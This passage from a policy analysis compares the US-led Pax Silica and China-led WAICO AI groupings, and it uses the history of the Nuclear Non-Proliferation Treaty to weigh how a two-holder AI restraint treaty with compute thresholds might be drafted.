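García Herrero forecasts an American AI club and a Chinese one. Pax Silica, the obvious candidate for the American club, brings together governments that want AI supply chains to depend less on China. WAICO, the obvious candidate for the Chinese one, offers its members, many of them developing countries, a voice in AI governance and better access to the technology. Neither grouping requires its members to forgo frontier AI, so neither is a restraint bloc.

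### What Pax Silica's members sign

The US State Department launched Pax Silica at a summit in Washington in December 2025. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, commits governments to very little. They "encourage" partnerships across the AI supply chain, "seek" to build trusted networks and data centres, and "intend" to cooperate more closely on economic and national security. The text creates no council, voting rule, budget or penalty.

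The main benefit is access to technology, though it is not guaranteed. Signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, from chips to applications. Japan had been a signatory for six months when Washington's June 2026 order cut it off from Anthropic's most capable models.

The declaration's closest thing to an obligation is a passage on enforcement, in which governments say they understand the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technology. But the passage refers to their "respective policies", so each government still decides what to protect. For example, a Dutch minister could sign the declaration and still approve a sale to a Chinese chip factory without violating it.

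*Pax Silica*, an analysis by Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new chip policy. But it sees a political message in the choice of members. It argues that Washington is separating allies, with whom it builds mutual dependence, from clients, who may buy chips and models on ordinary commercial terms. Allies would get priority if supplies were disrupted.

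The June order partly tested that prediction. Britain and Japan, both founding signatories, fared no better than countries outside the grouping. However, Elcano was writing mainly about chips, and Washington may treat a hardware shortage differently from a model it considers dangerous.

Elcano also expects the alliance to stop outsiders from controlling any bottleneck in the supply chain. It thinks the United States would try to prevent the rise of another ASML unless the new company worked closely with America and cut its ties to China. This would limit what some countries could build in chipmaking, but mostly countries outside the group.

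The money on offer is modest. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip infrastructure. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that announcing this intention did not appropriate the money, and that the records it examined do not show how much the department has spent. A separate project worth up to $50 million would use AI to help check cargo, beginning in Panama. Even if the fund received the full $250 million, an equal split among about 25 signatories would give each about $10 million, which would not compensate any of them for giving up frontier AI.

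At the second Pax Silica summit in June 2026, 35 governments signed a companion statement on AI opportunity. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), they committed themselves to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. It would be awkward for the United States to ask for a cap on training runs a year later, and for a government that took this commitment seriously to accept one.

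### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten Pax Silica members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. In January, Elcano had described India as shocked to be left out.

The new declaration is more specific about what members should protect. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The technologies include software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage. The infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and the digital platforms that manage them. The signatories also propose five working groups,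 on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

The signatories of the US-led declaration on AI supply chain security did not agree on a common list of controlled technologies or on binding joint limits on exports to China, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网). The working groups could still produce a list. If it covered the parameters of frontier models or very large chip clusters, Washington would have one of the tools that a restraint bloc needs. For now, the declaration aims to keep technology from hostile actors and does not limit which models a Japanese company may train.

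Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, said Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would sign the following week (박, 2026, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*). According to the Phoenix report, which draws on the Financial Times, the European Commission was also expected to sign, and some EU members feared that Washington's rules were too broad and might limit Europe's freedom to regulate.

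It is unclear whether any of the four then signed. On 24 November, *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still referred to the United States and nine others. Bureaucracy Times named the same ten in an article published on 3 December, though the text is dated 17 November. A three-week delay could be due to ordinary paperwork as easily as second thoughts.

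The signing came four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, so Washington was organising its partners against Chinese leverage over supply chains while preparing to talk to Beijing about AI risks. Linked blocs would require the United States to do both for years, and in November at least, neither prevented the other. China's foreign ministry did object the next day, saying that AI belonged to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles around it.

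### How the European Union joined Pax Silica

The EU attended the December 2025 launch only as a guest. Elcano thought this suited Washington, which preferred to deal with European countries one at a time, beginning with the Netherlands because of ASML.

France at first opposed the EU joining Pax Silica, Brookings reports, but the EU joined in late June 2026. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), a Swedish trade report, lists Germany, Greece and the Netherlands as joining at the same time. The Commission signed for the whole EU, so the declaration now extends to France too.

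The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says that international cooperation will contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty", and does not describe the signature as following an American lead. It mentions that the signature came shortly after a package of laws meant to strengthen that sovereignty. Five weeks after signing, the Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, very large computing centres backed by up to €10 billion of public money.

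This is how a government behaves when it joins a grouping to secure its supplies. Presenting a promise to forgo frontier AI as a step towards European sovereignty would have been much harder, as would opening the gigafactory tender a month after such a promise. The French objection is also a warning for anyone designing a US-led restraint bloc, because if a text with no binding duties could divide the EU, one that closed off Mistral's future as a frontier developer would divide it more.

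### WAICO's founding agreement

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, but no country formally announced it would join until a year later. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

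WAICO has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, and it has a secretariat in Shanghai. Pax Silica has a declaration and the support of an active US under secretary of state. A future American administration could let Pax Silica lapse by no longer calling meetings, whereas WAICO's members would have to dissolve an organisation.

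The known aims of the World AI Cooperation Organization are broad. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says members will respect the purposes of the UN Charter, work through extensive consultation, and promote AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body that links communications authorities in former Soviet states, adds the more practical aim of increasing access to AI technologies and services.

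Xinhua's summary of the agreement gives no rules on voting, dues, inspections or withdrawal. The voting rules would be especially useful to know because they would show whether the 28 other founders agreed to a Chinese privilege. A veto held only by China would be a kind of privilege, although over the organisation's decisions and not over who may build frontier AI. One vote per member would give China no such privilege.

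More states signed within weeks, including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, which relies on the South China Morning Post, reports that WAICO had 38 members by mid-August.

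### Why the membership counts differ

Published counts of Pax Silica's members range from 7 to 35, mostly because they were taken on different dates or are based on different documents.

| Date | Document | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Pax Silica Declaration | 7 |
| August to September 2026 | Pax Silica Declaration | 24 to 26 |
| June 2026 | Statement on AI opportunity | 35 |
| 15 November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | 10 |
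| 16 July 2026 | WAICO agreement | 29 |
| Mid-August 2026 | WAICO agreement | 38 |

The Next Web names the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel as the seven founders of Pax Silica. Elcano lists nine members because it includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, which both took part in the launch. The Netherlands appears to have signed only in June 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* gives eleven, probably because it counts states that joined in the months after the launch.

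Ten countries signed in a single week in June. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan after that summit, or 26 in total. The Next Web counts 25, which would fit the same list without Taiwan, and Brookings counts 24. The ten signatories of November are a subset of this group, so the figure of ten does not mean that members left.

Canada attended the launch as a guest, but no count of the original declaration's signatories includes it. Bean reports that critics call the membership inconsistent because of this. The American grouping includes Kazakhstan, which borders both Russia and China, but not Canada, a close ally that shares intelligence with Washington.

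### Whether any member has promised to forgo frontier AI

No member of Pax Silica made such a promise by joining. The declaration lists "frontier foundation models" among the areas where signatories should work together, and several of them are trying to build better ones. South Korea's government supports competing groups of companies in a national project to develop foundation models. The country's science ministry, cited by Brookings, credits South Korea with eight notable models in 2025, against 59 for the United States and 35 for China.

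The same is very probably true of WAICO. Xinhua's summary mentions no promise to hold back, and Chinese state media would be very unlikely to leave out such a large concession by Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. Such a promise would also fit poorly with the organisation's aim of widening access to AI.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declarations | Intergovernmental organisation founded by a signed agreement |
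| What members are asked to do | Cooperate on supply chains and on protecting sensitive technology | Cooperate on AI development and governance |
| What members are offered | Access to American and allied technology, some investment | Access to AI technologies and services, training |
| How it takes decisions | No formal procedure; five working groups proposed | Secretariat in Shanghai; voting rules not public |
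| Promise to forgo frontier AI | None | None known |

The US-led and China-led groupings are both for supply and access, so their growth in 2026 is not evidence that restraint blocs are forming. Forty governments might sign a text that imposes no burden on them and later refuse one that would close their laboratories.

The groupings could still make a later restraint bloc easier to set up. Pax Silica brings together officials from most of the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and those officials would have to run any system of chip controls such as Belfield's. WAICO gives Beijing a permanent office and regular meetings with dozens of governments. But each leading power would have to add the bloc's central obligation after members had joined on other terms. Some would leave, and others would ask for much more than $10 million.

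### Chinese technology and Chinese privilege

Under the bloc view, China's partners would mirror America's allies by accepting a Chinese lead and rejecting an American one. The language Beijing uses to recruit members makes this harder to believe, though WAICO's growth seems at first to support it.

China uses *digital sovereignty* to mean each state's right to govern its own digital technology without interference. A Chinese position paper released on 23 July 2026, a week after the signing in Shanghai, says that countries "all have the right to independently choose their paths" in developing it, The Next Web reports. European governments use the phrase mostly to mean control over their own infrastructure and data, while China's version is more of a claim against other governments, specifically Washington.

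A Chinese-led restraint bloc would ask Pakistan to give up part of the freedom that the position paper describes. China could reasonably answer that a sovereign state is free to renounce a technology, as most states have renounced nuclear weapons. But it would be an odd argument for China to make, because it has spent years telling the same partners that no one should dictate what they build.

Xi's other theme causes a similar problem. At the conference in Shanghai, he argued that no single country should monopolise AI, and called its development a symphony rather than a solo performance. A two-holder agreement would replace a monopoly by one country with joint control by two. At the same event, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, rejected that too, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

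WAICO's members have said little that would count as accepting a Chinese privilege. Kazakhstan has come closest. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said in Shanghai that he appreciated China's leadership in establishing WAICO and thought the organisation could become a leading international institution. Such praise is expected from a guest at a founding ceremony, and nothing in the reported remarks suggests that China may build systems that Kazakhstan may not.

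Russia's position has to be inferred from the statements it signs. It joined a statement on AI by leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic grouping in Eurasia. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces the text, which starts from "mutual trust, mutual benefit, equality, consultation" and lists nine member states, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Iran. India is also a member but is not listed. Equality is a standard word in such documents, and Russia's signature proves little. Still, Russia treats its nuclear arsenal as proof of its rank, so it would probably resist a treaty that required it and other countries to hold back on AI while China went ahead.

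Pakistan was presumably thinking of American export controls when it complained at the UN about the denial of technology, but the complaint would apply equally to a Chinese rule that forbade Pakistani laboratories to train large models. Pakistan might make an exception for China, which is its friend and sells it weapons, but China has not yet asked it to accept such a rule.

Indonesia is a founding member of WAICO and has stayed out of Pax Silica, but it relies heavily on American chips and so has not rejected the American lead in practice. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) reports that a data-centre campus on the Indonesian island of Batam is due to run 170,000 Nvidia accelerators from early 2027. An Australian company will operate the campus, and Indonesia will supply the land and power.

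Brazil's membership is compatible with almost any view of China. A government could join because it wants a Chinese-led order, cheap models and training, or a seat in every organisation that might write the rules. The last two motives don't require it to believe that China is entitled to any privilege.

China's partners have accepted Chinese technology and, in some cases, Chinese leadership of a new organisation. Beijing has not tested them as Washington tested its allies in June. It has not, for example, told Pakistan which model its hospitals may use or asked Brazil to cancel a training run. Until it makes such demands, nobody can know whether its partners would comply.

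The other half of the mirror claim is that China's partners reject the American lead. This fits Iran and perhaps Russia, but not Kazakhstan or Indonesia. Wong and colleagues add Malaysia as another exception. Its former trade minister said explicitly that neutrality includes getting chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. Malaysia does 13% of the world's outsourced chip packaging and testing, so it has a lot to lose by choosing a side.

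### What open-weight models give China's partners

Beijing's most popular offer, Alibaba's Qwen models, does not depend on WAICO. The Next Web, citing Hugging Face figures, reports that Qwen passed three billion downloads in six months, while Google's Gemma had 418 million and Meta's Llama 227 million across 2026. Developers have made more than 300,000 new models from Qwen.

Downloads are a rough measure, because one company's automated systems can fetch the same model thousands of times. But the number of derived models suggests that many people are adapting Qwen. A Brazilian hospital could download a Qwen model, train it further on Portuguese-language medical records and run it on its own computers. It could do this without an Alibaba account and without Brazil signing any agreement.

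Publishing Chinese AI models rewards China's partners without requiring restraint from them, but a hospital in Japan can download the same models. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing their next models, it would punish both Pakistan and Japan.

Open models affect the earlier inequality in two ways that partly cancel out. They reduce the inducement, T, because a state gets them whether or not it joins a Chinese bloc, and only what Beijing can withhold counts. They also reduce C, the loss from forgoing frontier AI, because the state can use them instead. If free models are worth 2 on the earlier scale, an inducement of 3 falls to 1 and a loss of 5 falls to 3, so the margin for joining stays the same.

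Open models would weaken Beijing's power to enforce the bargain, because a partner that broke its promise would lose only 1 instead of 3. They could thus make it easier for Pakistan both to promise restraint and to abandon it. They also help any state that wants to catch up, because its engineers can start from a strong model. A Chinese government that wanted a real restraint bloc would have to consider publishing less, which would make it somewhat less popular in the countries it hoped to recruit.

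Training is easier to withhold. China has committed 5,000 AI training places to developing countries, according to state media, but nobody has made them conditional on a promise of restraint.

### Kazakhstan and the draft letter

Kazakhstan has signed both the Pax Silica Declaration and the WAICO agreement. It also joined the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's statement and signed the September call for control of frontier AI models. The four texts have different sponsors and partly conflicting purposes, and none has required Kazakhstan to give anything up.

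It is the only state that Brookings names in both groupings. The Next Web says the two lists overlap but names no other states. In Southeast Asia, no state is known to have signed both agreements. Singapore and the Philippines have signed Pax Silica, while Indonesia, Laos, Brunei and Vietnam have signed the WAICO agreement.

The US government was relaxed about such choices at first. At an event in January 2026, Helberg said he was not interested in a "purity test" for countries that work with China, because by that standard "you would quickly run out of friends". Wong and colleagues contrast this with the draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August.

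The draft, addressed to the 35 signatories of the June statement on AI opportunity, said that signing the Pax Silica Declaration is a commitment and that they cannot combine it with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It added that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The text did not name China or WAICO, but its timing left little doubt about the target.

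The draft had no date, Reuters could not establish whether the department would ever send it, and the department declined to comment. The Next Web described it as still unsent later in August, and in early September Wong and colleagues also treated sending it as an open question. The draft is therefore evidence of what some American officials want, but not yet of official US demands.

The demand would also have little basis in the Pax Silica Declaration, which it cites. The declaration does not forbid members to join other groupings, and at least nine of the 35 addressees had not signed it. Kazakhstan could reply that it has kept every commitment it made. Washington could still insist, because it controls access to American chips, but it would be changing the terms of membership after countries had joined.

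If the letter did go out, Kazakhstan would lose little technology by leaving WAICO, because its companies could still download Qwen. It would lose training places and a voice in a new organisation, and it would offend a powerful neighbour, which would probably worry Tokayev most. Other governments would make similar calculations. Science and Technology Daily cites a September report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found many middle powers "joining everything" instead of choosing sides.

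Membership in both groupings does little harm while they provide supply and access, but it would become a serious problem if they turned into restraint blocs. Suppose Kazakhstan promised both Washington and Beijing to forgo frontier AI, and American inspectors then suspected a hidden training run. If Washington cut off chip supplies, Kazakhstan could ask Beijing for replacements and argue that it had satisfied the Chinese inspectors. Each power's penalty would work only if the other joined in, so the two would need an agreement on shared members before they could discipline any of them. They could have such an agreement only if the blocs were linked. A state under both sets of inspectors could then be one of the few places where the two powers check the same laboratory.

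Kazakhstan might not stay in both groupings if each imposed serious duties. Belonging to both is attractive now because it brings two sets of benefits and few obligations. With serious duties, it would also bring two inspectorates, two sets of rules and a constant risk that obeying one power would anger the other. Governments might then choose a single grouping without a letter from Washington, but many could just as well choose neither.

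## Whether states can join one treaty without recognising a rival's status

In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly sponsored the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which both could keep their nuclear weapons and almost all other members had to forgo them. Allies of both countries joined it. The NPT is therefore the best historical test of the claim that one power's allies will refuse a treaty that privileges its rival. It had 191 parties in May 2026, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

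The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives its members unequal rights. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over their weapons or help others build them. All other members promise never to acquire such weapons and must admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

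West Germany was in much the same position as an American ally facing an AI treaty that gives privileges to both the United States and its rival. It relied on American forces for protection against the Soviet Union. When it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it promised the other parties, including the Soviet Union, not to build nuclear weapons, even though the treaty let the Soviet Union keep its own.

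### A date instead of a list of names

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, but it does not name the states that qualify. Five countries did: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which first tested a device in October 1964.

The Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, traces the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states to the draft that the American and Soviet delegations presented on 24 August 1967. The cut-off was already almost eight months in the past, so no government could rush to test a bomb and qualify. Without a cut-off, any state that tested later could have claimed the status. India exploded a device in 1974 and still does not count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

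The rule also spared Washington an awkward decision about China. In 1968 the United States still recognised the government in Taiwan as the government of China, and Taiwan was one of the treaty's original members, as NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, notes. The government in Beijing had the bomb but had not signed, and UNODA dates Washington's recognition of it to 1 January 1979. Because the rule relied on a date, an American senator could vote for the NPT in 1969 without deciding whether Beijing deserved its weapons or was the government of China. If Beijing ever joined, its status under the treaty would follow from its 1964 nuclear test.

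The definition applies only "for the purposes of this Treaty", and the preamble gives the elimination of all nuclear stockpiles as an aim. A government could therefore join and still describe the five countries' weapons as a temporary fact that it hoped to change. In a memorandum to parliament, printed in Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* (1973), the West German government recalled that in 1967 it had asked, unsuccessfully, for a treaty that did not divide states into the privileged and those with lesser rights. By 1973 it was defending the disarmament clause as the only practical leverage other states had over the nuclear powers. That argument comes close to recognising a privilege, though a minister could still deny it.

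The precedent is weaker for China than it first appears, because China joined the treaty only in 1992, thirteen years after the United States recognised its government. The date rule therefore never had to work with an unrecognised nuclear power inside the treaty. The rival whose privilege American allies had to accept was the Soviet Union.

### Three capitals in which to join

A treaty usually has one depositary, the government or organisation that receives each state's ratification. The NPT has three: the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia. A state can join through any of them, so it does not need the approval of a government that refuses to recognise it.

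The method for joining a treaty without recognising a rival's status comes from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25*, by the American negotiator, Harriman, describes how a dispute over unrecognised governments nearly delayed that treaty. Washington wanted as many members as possible, but the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, would not accept a ratification from Chiang Kai-shek's government in Taiwan, which Moscow did not recognise "even as existing". Harriman suggested a rule under which any of the three depositaries, the governments that receive ratifications, could keep such a government out. The British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, pointed out that this would give each of them a veto.

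Harriman and Gromyko agreed orally that Moscow would refuse Chiang's papers, Washington could accept them, and neither would publicly dispute the other's decision. Washington could likewise refuse papers from governments it did not recognise. Harriman needed a way to explain this to the Senate without naming Taiwan, so Gromyko agreed that he could call the government "x".

East Germany soon tested the arrangement when it signed in Moscow in August 1963. The Press' *E. GERMANY REJECTED* (1963) reports that Britain refused to accept the Soviet Union's notification of the signature. West Germany hesitated for eleven days because East Germany had signed, then signed in all three capitals with a declaration that it still did not recognise East Germany. NZPA-Reuter's *W. Germany Signs Pact* describes the West German envoy in Moscow telling surprised Soviet diplomats that he had nothing to say.

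The NPT used the same method and opened membership to "all States", so no one had to decide which governments qualified. East Germany deposited its ratification in Moscow on 31 October 1969. Cambodia joined through Washington in 1972 and again through Moscow in 1987, under a different government.

Every member can hold a state to its promise, whichever capital the state uses to join. In 1954 West Germany promised its Western allies that it would not manufacture nuclear weapons on its territory. The memorandum to the Deutscher Bundestag explains that the NPT extended this promise to acquiring them by any means, anywhere, and made it binding towards every member. West Germany's allies and the Soviet Union could therefore both invoke it.

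### What West Germany asked for

Leading West German politicians fought the treaty. In January 1968 the finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, told Henry Kissinger that he would resign from the cabinet if West Germany signed, according to a secret history later declassified by the U.S. Department of State (2018). Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger was more cautious and wanted to see the full text. West Germany signed on 28 November 1969, weeks after Willy Brandt had replaced Kiesinger, and ratified on 2 May 1975. The change of government clearly helped, but Brandt's government also had a list of conditions.

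NATO's nuclear arrangements were the most delicate issue for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States kept nuclear warheads in West Germany, and in a war German aircraft and missiles would have carried some of them. A strict reading of the treaty's ban on transfers might have ended this arrangement. American officials therefore wrote an interpretation under which the treaty forbids only handing over bombs and warheads or control of them. Allies could still provide aircraft, take part in joint planning and host American warheads, because the treaty does not mention these activities. Under the same interpretation, the treaty would no longer apply if NATO decided to go to war.

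The United States showed this interpretation to the Soviet government on 28 April 1967, and the Soviet government did not comment. Timerbaev's account suggests that the silence was deliberate, since Gromyko's instructions in 1966 had been not to let NATO's nuclear consultations block a treaty. In exchange, the United States gave up plans for a jointly owned NATO nuclear force. The question was not permanently settled, and in April 2015 Russia accused the United States and its allies of breaking the treaty (Alberque 2017).

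An AI treaty might similarly need to leave some arrangements between allies unaddressed. Suppose it forbade states that hold frontier models from transferring them. The United States could still keep a model under its own control in a Japanese data centre and let Japan's armed forces use it in an emergency. China would have to leave this arrangement unchallenged, and would probably want something in return.

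West Germany also feared that the NPT might outlast NATO, leaving it without nuclear weapons or American protection. In November 1969 US Secretary of State Rogers asked President Nixon to approve a public statement reaffirming the commitment to European security. He wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* that the statement "in no way adds to our existing international commitments". Wilson Center's *State Department Telegram 199360 to US Embassy Bonn* (1969) records that Rogers repeated the guarantee at the signing and rejected any right to intervene in West Germany by force. Moscow had claimed such a right under the UN Charter's clauses on the enemy states of the Second World War.

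The statement required little new commitment from the United States because American troops in Germany already backed the guarantee it rested on. A promise of access to American AI models would have less backing after the order of June 2026.

Inspections took the longest to settle. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, already inspected its members' nuclear plants and legally owned the material in them. Its members did not want a second set of inspectors, but Moscow refused to give Euratom a special place in the treaty. On 1 September 1967 the Soviet negotiator offered wording that let states make inspection agreements with the IAEA "individually or together with other States". Both sides understood the last four words to include Euratom.

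The West German and Italian ambassadors to NATO still objected. The Italian ambassador saw a hidden "guillotine" that would start IAEA inspections automatically if the talks with Euratom ran out of time. The West German government later counted the removal of this guillotine among its successes. In July 1968 the five Euratom members without nuclear weapons agreed not to ratify the treaty until Euratom and the IAEA reached a satisfactory agreement, which took until April 1973. Euratom kept its own inspectors, and the IAEA would verify their work.

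Bonn also wanted to protect commercial secrets, so it pressed successfully for the principle that instruments should measure the flow of nuclear material at certain strategic points, which reduced the need for inspectors to look around a whole plant. In May 1968 American officials told Australia that any state could object to an inspector from a country that had not accepted inspections itself. The Soviet Union had not offered to accept them, so an American ally could turn Soviet inspectors away.

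These rules suggest a better solution to the problem of Chinese inspectors in Tokyo than having only Americans inspect Japan's laboratories. A body run by US allies could inspect the laboratories, an international staff could check its findings, and Japan could refuse particular inspectors. Meters could record how much computing a data centre used, so that nobody had to read a company's code. China would get evidence that did not depend on American assurances. However, the system would require trustworthy meters and a new allied inspectorate, whereas the Euratom states already had an inspectorate.

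The last condition concerned East Germany (the GDR). When West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it sent a note to every government with which it had diplomatic relations, declaring that its signature "does not imply recognition of the GDR" and created no legal relations with it (IALANA, *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975*, 2020). Nobody contradicted the note. The two German states signed a treaty on their own relations in December 1972, before West Germany ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the 1975 declaration did not mention recognition.

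Japan could attach a statement like West Germany's to an AI treaty, for instance that ratifying it concedes nothing on the Senkaku Islands. Beijing would find it much harder to ignore a statement that China's frontier programme was illegitimate. West Germany's note denied the status of East Germany, which also had no nuclear weapons, but did not declare the Soviet arsenal illegitimate. It is therefore no precedent for joining a treaty while openly rejecting the standing of one of the powers that lead it.

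### Japan and Romania

Japan took even longer than West Germany. It signed in February 1970 and ratified in June 1976, almost eight years after the treaty opened.

| State | Position in 1968 | Signed | Ratified or acceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | Soviet ally | July 1968 | October 1969 |
| Romania | Soviet ally | July 1968 | February 1970 |
| West Germany | US ally | November 1969 | May 1975 |
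| Japan | US ally | February 1970 | June 1976 |
| China | Nuclear power outside the treaty | Did not sign | March 1992 |

Japan shared some of West Germany's concerns, including fair treatment for its nuclear industry, and wanted inspection terms no worse than Euratom's. It also had a nuclear-armed neighbour, China. A Brazilian diplomat, João Augusto de Araújo Castro, said in 1968 that the treaty served France and China by keeping their potential rivals, Germany and Japan, from getting the bomb, even though neither France nor China was likely to sign. Japan ratified the treaty while China still had no obligations under it. At the time, Japan had an American security guarantee, and it had established relations with China in 1972.

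For fifty years, Japan has belonged to a treaty that gives China a special position, so it is hard to argue that Japan could never join one. But Japan took more than six years to ratify that treaty after signing it.

Romania objected from inside the Soviet alliance. It wanted the nuclear powers to take concrete steps within five years to reduce and eventually eliminate their weapons. When the Warsaw Pact's leaders met in Sofia on 6 and 7 March 1968, the Soviet Union rejected this, arguing that it would wreck cooperation on the treaty. The other six members at the meeting backed the Soviet draft. At Romania's suggestion, however, amendments to the NPT bind only the members that ratify them, so a majority cannot impose new duties on the others.

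Romania's complaint about disarmament applied to the Soviet arsenal as much as to the American one. It asked for limits on all the nuclear powers, and signed anyway when it didn't get them. Romania's position resembles the middle powers' dislike of both holders more than a refusal to accept the rival's lead. The Soviet Union's other allies accepted the American privilege quickly, but Moscow had far more control over them than Beijing has over Pakistan or Brazil.

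The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and this vote did not follow the alliances either. IAEA records show that Cuba, which depended on the Soviet Union, voted against it along with Albania, Tanzania and Zambia. France and Portugal, both American allies, abstained.

### India's refusal

India abstained too, and has never joined. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. American records collected in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describe India as having "China at her back, and Pakistan lurking on the sidelines". The treaty would have let China keep its bomb while India gave up the option of building one.

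India and Japan faced the same nuclear-armed neighbour, but Japan joined the treaty and India refused. Both objected to the treaty's inequality on principle, so the difference probably owes a great deal to Japan's alliance with the United States. The nuclear powers offered unprotected states Security Council Resolution 255, which promised help against nuclear attack. The West German government judged that the resolution added nothing to West Germany's security, because the Council would have to approve any action and each permanent member had a veto. India had only this resolution to rely on, while West Germany also had NATO.

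A two-holder AI treaty might therefore face less resistance from America's formal allies than from countries, such as India, that fear one of the holders and have no protector. India, Pakistan and Israel had some of the strongest reasons to refuse the NPT, and all three stayed out and built nuclear weapons, even though nearly every other state joined.

### Drafting a date rule for AI

The simplest AI version would copy the wording about nuclear tests. It would define a holder as any state where a developer had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations before a certain date. Belfield writes that 10²⁶ had emerged by 2024 as a threshold for extra government scrutiny.

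The rule would need a cut-off date that had already passed, as the 1967 date had. With a future date, countries would race to qualify. Japan's planned Noetra cluster, for example, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks at the chip speed assumed earlier. But a past training run is hard to verify. Instruments in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion, whereas the evidence of a training run is mostly in a company's files.

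The threshold might also select the wrong states. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less than a thirtieth of the compute it requires. China may have trained larger models since, but Beijing would have to open company records to prove it. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would admit China, and probably France because of Mistral.

A measure of computing capacity works better. On the UN scientific panel's figures, China's share of about 15% is larger than that of all countries outside the two leaders combined. A treaty could therefore include this clause:

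> For the purposes of this Agreement, a holder is a State whose territory contained more than one-eighth of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers on 1 January 2026. This status gives a holder no right to train models above the limit that applies to other Parties.

The first sentence gives special status to the countries that owned the most chips on a past date, which selects the United States and China without naming either. Countries can't race to qualify because the date has passed, and no state has to vote on whether China deserves the status. However, the panel's figures are estimates, and China could have uncounted clusters. Negotiators would have to agree on one set of figures before they signed. They would also have to justify the measure to countries such as India, which could fairly ask why owning the most chips should bring special status.

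Defining the holders is thus awkward but possible, but it is harder to define what everyone else must give up, because AI capabilities keep advancing. The NPT forbids the same object today as it did in 1968. Belfield notes that GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-2, and that another increase of that size was possible by 2030. Compute thresholds for AI are usually meant to rise over time so that they cover only the largest systems. They are also a rough substitute for capability, which developers often discover only after training.

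If the limit stayed fixed, better methods would gradually let Japan build more dangerous models within it, and inspectors would have to keep revising the rule. If the limit rose, Japan could build in 2030 what only the holders had built in 2026. Japan would give up being first but keep its industry, which is a much smaller sacrifice than permanent abstention. However, a rising limit would only delay the spread of each dangerous capability by a few years. That might be enough for a treaty meant to buy time for safety research, but not for one meant to prevent most countries from having such systems.

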